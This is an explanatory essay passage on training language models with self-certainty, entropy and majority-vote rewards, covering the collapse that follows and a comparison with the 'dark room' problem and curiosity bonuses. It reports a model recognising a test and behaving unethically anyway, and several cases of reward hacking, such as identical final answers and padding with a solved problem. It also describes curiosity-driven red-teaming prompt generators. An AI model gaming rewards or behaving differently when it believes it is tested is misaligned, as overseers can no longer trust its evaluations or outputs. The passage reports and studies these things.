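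The main evidence comes from tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model sometimes recognised a scenario as an artificial test and behaved unethically anyway, and how often it did so depended on the kind of test it took the scenario to be. This pattern fits a model that acts out whatever suits the scene better than one with stable preferences. But this explanation came after the results, and it would have fitted a refusal too. It is open to the complaint Sun and Firestone made about predictive theories of the brain, and it doesn't yet have a full mathematical model.

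Predicting its own output doesn't by itself lead a language model to a dark room. If a model gives two tokens equal probability and samples from its own predictions, it writes each of them half the time, at 1 bit of surprisal per token. A surprise-minimising agent would instead steer towards passages where every token was certain. A language model becomes such an agent only if someone rewards it for predictability.

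### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Several research groups did this in 2025, for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning, but it usually needs problems with known answers, and they wanted to do without them. Most of them used a method called GRPO, in which the model answers each problem several times. Each answer's score is

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

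and training makes the answers with high scores more likely.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared three rewards that use only the model's own probabilities. One is the average entropy of the next-token predictions, with its sign reversed. Another is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, which is the SMiRL reward applied to the model's own words. The third, self-certainty, is the average divergence of the model's prediction p from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability:

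self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

For a vocabulary of only two tokens, the values are:

| Probability of the likelier token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.469 bits | 0.737 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.081 bits | 2.329 bits |

Entropy can't fall below zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit. None of the three rewards depends on whether the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three reduce the entropy of the model's output.

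Rewarding a model for self-certainty works surprisingly well at first. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 maths problems. The table compares the self-certainty reward with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Self-certainty | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
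| MATH500 (harder maths) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval-O (working out a program's output) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

The self-certainty reward nearly matched the usual method on maths and beat it on code, which was not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues think this is because it rewards the whole chain of reasoning, not just the final answer.

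Some of the gain, however, comes from the model learning to finish its answers and put them in the required box. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model, the number of correct MATH500 answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288 in 20 steps, while the number correct in any format went from 291 to 289.

### Collapse

Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested began to get worse after about 20 steps. The table gives their MATH500 scores with the self-certainty reward.

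| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

The Instruct version, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained nothing. The maths version kept improving, probably because it already knew enough maths for its confident answers to be right. Training of Qwen2.5-3B with the other two rewards broke down completely within 40 steps.

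Zhang and colleagues blame overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" tend to come at uncertain points in an argument, so a reward for certainty makes them rarer. In one problem, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder of a long polynomial division. Before training, it found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept checking until it ran out of space. After 40 steps with the entropy reward, it gave the right answer in a short response. After 80 steps, it added up the terms wrongly, answered −5x + 3 and didn't check its work.

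The decline in reasoning may be smaller than reported. The reported number of correct answers in any format fell from 291 to 235 by step 40, but the breakdown in the paper's table adds up to 261 for that step. The column totals for right and wrong answers appear to be swapped.

Zhao and colleagues found no such decline with self-certainty, even after two passes through the same problems, but they did see collapse in other versions of the experiment. An entropy reward made the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B produce the same character whatever the prompt. Their original settings also failed on a model with 7 billion parameters, which solved the problem it was given and then started on an unrelated one. They fixed this by changing the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers.

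Later results are closer to those of Zhang and colleagues. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), all three models trained for self-certainty improved at first and then got worse. In two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on held-out maths problems fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a model trained on self-certainty alone ended up producing templates of about 100 tokens, with an entropy between 0.03 and 0.17.

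When Lu and colleagues rewarded certainty only on the most certain tenth of tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then dropped sharply. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain. Their method compares answers at several levels of certainty and gives a reward of 1 only to answers that beat at least three quarters of the others. With it, Qwen3-1.7B's average over 12 tests rose from 39.2 to 45.3 per cent by the end of training, compared with 43.8 per cent for training on correct answers. The average had peaked at 46.6 per cent, so the method reduced the decline but didn't remove it.

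### Rewarding agreement

A related method rewards answers that match the most common answer in the group. This reward can make accuracy rise and then fall. Suppose a model gets one problem right 60 per cent of the time, and on another gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. Training on the majority vote pushes the first problem to 100 per cent correct and the second to 0, so average accuracy rises from 45 to 50 per cent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right.

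But the model can earn the same reward by giving one answer to every problem. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained the model on 17,398 maths problems. Its accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun writing almost random tokens followed by the same final answer for nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour maximises the reward.

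In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B still reasoned coherently after 846 training steps on science problems. It reached the correct result, such as 68.4 grams of sugar, but then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed on 0, so they all earned the full reward. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), this kind of collapse barely changed a model's scores on tests outside maths, possibly because it spoiled the final answer but left most of the reasoning intact.

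Researchers can keep the early gains by stopping training before it collapses, but they need a small set of problems with known answers to know when to stop. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), training on small datasets also prevents collapse. Other safeguards include combining several internal rewards and monitoring for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the vote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward still comes from the model's own answers, so nothing independent guarantees that they are correct.

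### Is this a dark room?

These studies describe their results as reward hacking, overconfidence or model collapse. Wang does make the comparison with a dark room, but for a different reward, which is given for predicting what the environment will show next.

Under GRPO, even a small prediction reward can dominate training. Suppose eight attempts all fail the task, and four of them earn 0.02 for good predictions while the other four earn 0.01. The average is 0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of +1 and −1. The scores would be the same if four attempts had completed the task for a reward of 1 and four had failed. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller wouldn't change the scores, because the standard deviation would also be ten times smaller.

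Confidence rewards have something in common with the dark room. Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so the model largely determines its own input while answering. It can make that input about as monotonous as possible by repeating a single character forever.

The closest match to the dark-room problem is an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to measure self-certainty. After about 100 steps, the model being trained learned to make its output easier to predict by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised its average certainty, but its accuracy collapsed. For example, if 300 tokens of solution average 0.5 bits of surprisal and 300 tokens of padding average 0.1, the whole answer averages 0.3.

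The dark-room comparison fits confidence training poorly because a language model trained this way predicts only its own words. It can be certain of them and still get the maths wrong, whereas an agent in a dark room predicts the room correctly. Confidence training is closer to representation collapse, in which a model also produces its own prediction targets. The dark-room comparison fits majority voting even less well, because that reward depends only on the final answer and the rest of the text can be unpredictable, as it was for Shafayat and colleagues.

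### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Training on correct answers can also make a model's output less varied, so that it stops trying alternatives. Some researchers therefore add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, which is roughly the opposite of a confidence reward. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), a 2025 method, bases this bonus on the perplexity of each answer. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits, so an average of 0.5 gives 1.41 and an average of 2 gives 4. According to *SCARL* (2026), CDE sets an upper limit on the bonus and reduces it over the course of training.

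The upper limit on the bonus matters because a wrong answer can be more surprising than a right one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the bonus is 0.4 times the perplexity. A correct answer with a perplexity of 1.41 gets 1.56 in total, and a wrong one with a perplexity of 4 gets 1.6, so training favours the wrong answer. If the bonus can't exceed 0.5, the correct answer gets 1.5 and the wrong one gets 0.5.

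Limiting the bonus doesn't help when every attempt in the group is wrong and the designer adds the bonus before the division in GRPO's formula. The bonus alone then decides which attempts score highest, and the division scales it back up however small it is. Training would favour the most erratic answers on the problems the model can't solve. EAS, another method listed in *SCARL*, avoids this rescaling by adding a limited entropy bonus to the score after the division.

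The length of an answer can also distort the reward. A bonus for total surprisal would favour longer answers, because every extra token adds to the sum. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but can create others. Zhao and colleagues found that answers became very short when they rewarded total log-probability and too long when they rewarded the average.

Researchers also use curiosity rewards to search for prompts that make a model misbehave. One model writes test prompts and earns a reward when the answer from the model being tested breaks a rule. Without a novelty bonus, the prompt writer can keep repeating one successful prompt. The bonus makes it look for different weaknesses, though it can also favour odd prompts that no user would write.

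### When varied output counts as curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that none of this makes a language model curious. Schmidhuber, whose 1991 design started much of this research, is one of the authors. In normal use, a model's weights don't change. Raising the temperature, which makes its choices more random, or picking the best of many attempts changes how researchers sample from the model, but not what it has learned about its environment. They propose four criteria for a curious agent, each with a test:

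| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| It improves those predictions through interaction | Its error falls further than that of a copy that didn't see the observations |
| It chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them | Among equally useful actions it prefers the informative one, and stops doing so when researchers remove the curiosity signal |
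| It keeps what it has learned | Its predictions stay accurate after its context is cleared, unless its stored memory is erased too |

An open-ended curious agent would also have to choose what to investigate. By these criteria, CDE's perplexity bonus measures the wrong thing. It is high when the model's own answer is unusual, but an unusual answer may not give the model any information about the world.

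One objection is that a model does learn from the text in its context. If it reads a record of tosses from the workshop, it can work out which coin is being used and predict the next toss better. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two criteria. But the model doesn't choose the workshop for what it expects to learn there, and it loses the knowledge once the record drops out of its context. Raising the temperature would only make it move between the three rooms at random.

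A system called WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment works. It revises them after each observation and uses a curiosity reward to choose actions, without changing the language model's weights. It got its best results when the reward was based on prediction error. A reward for learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

That success shows a weakness in the third criterion. Amayuelas and colleagues want the agent to act where it expects its predictions to improve, but they accept prediction error as a measure of this. In the static room, prediction error stays at 1 bit per toss, but the predictions never improve.
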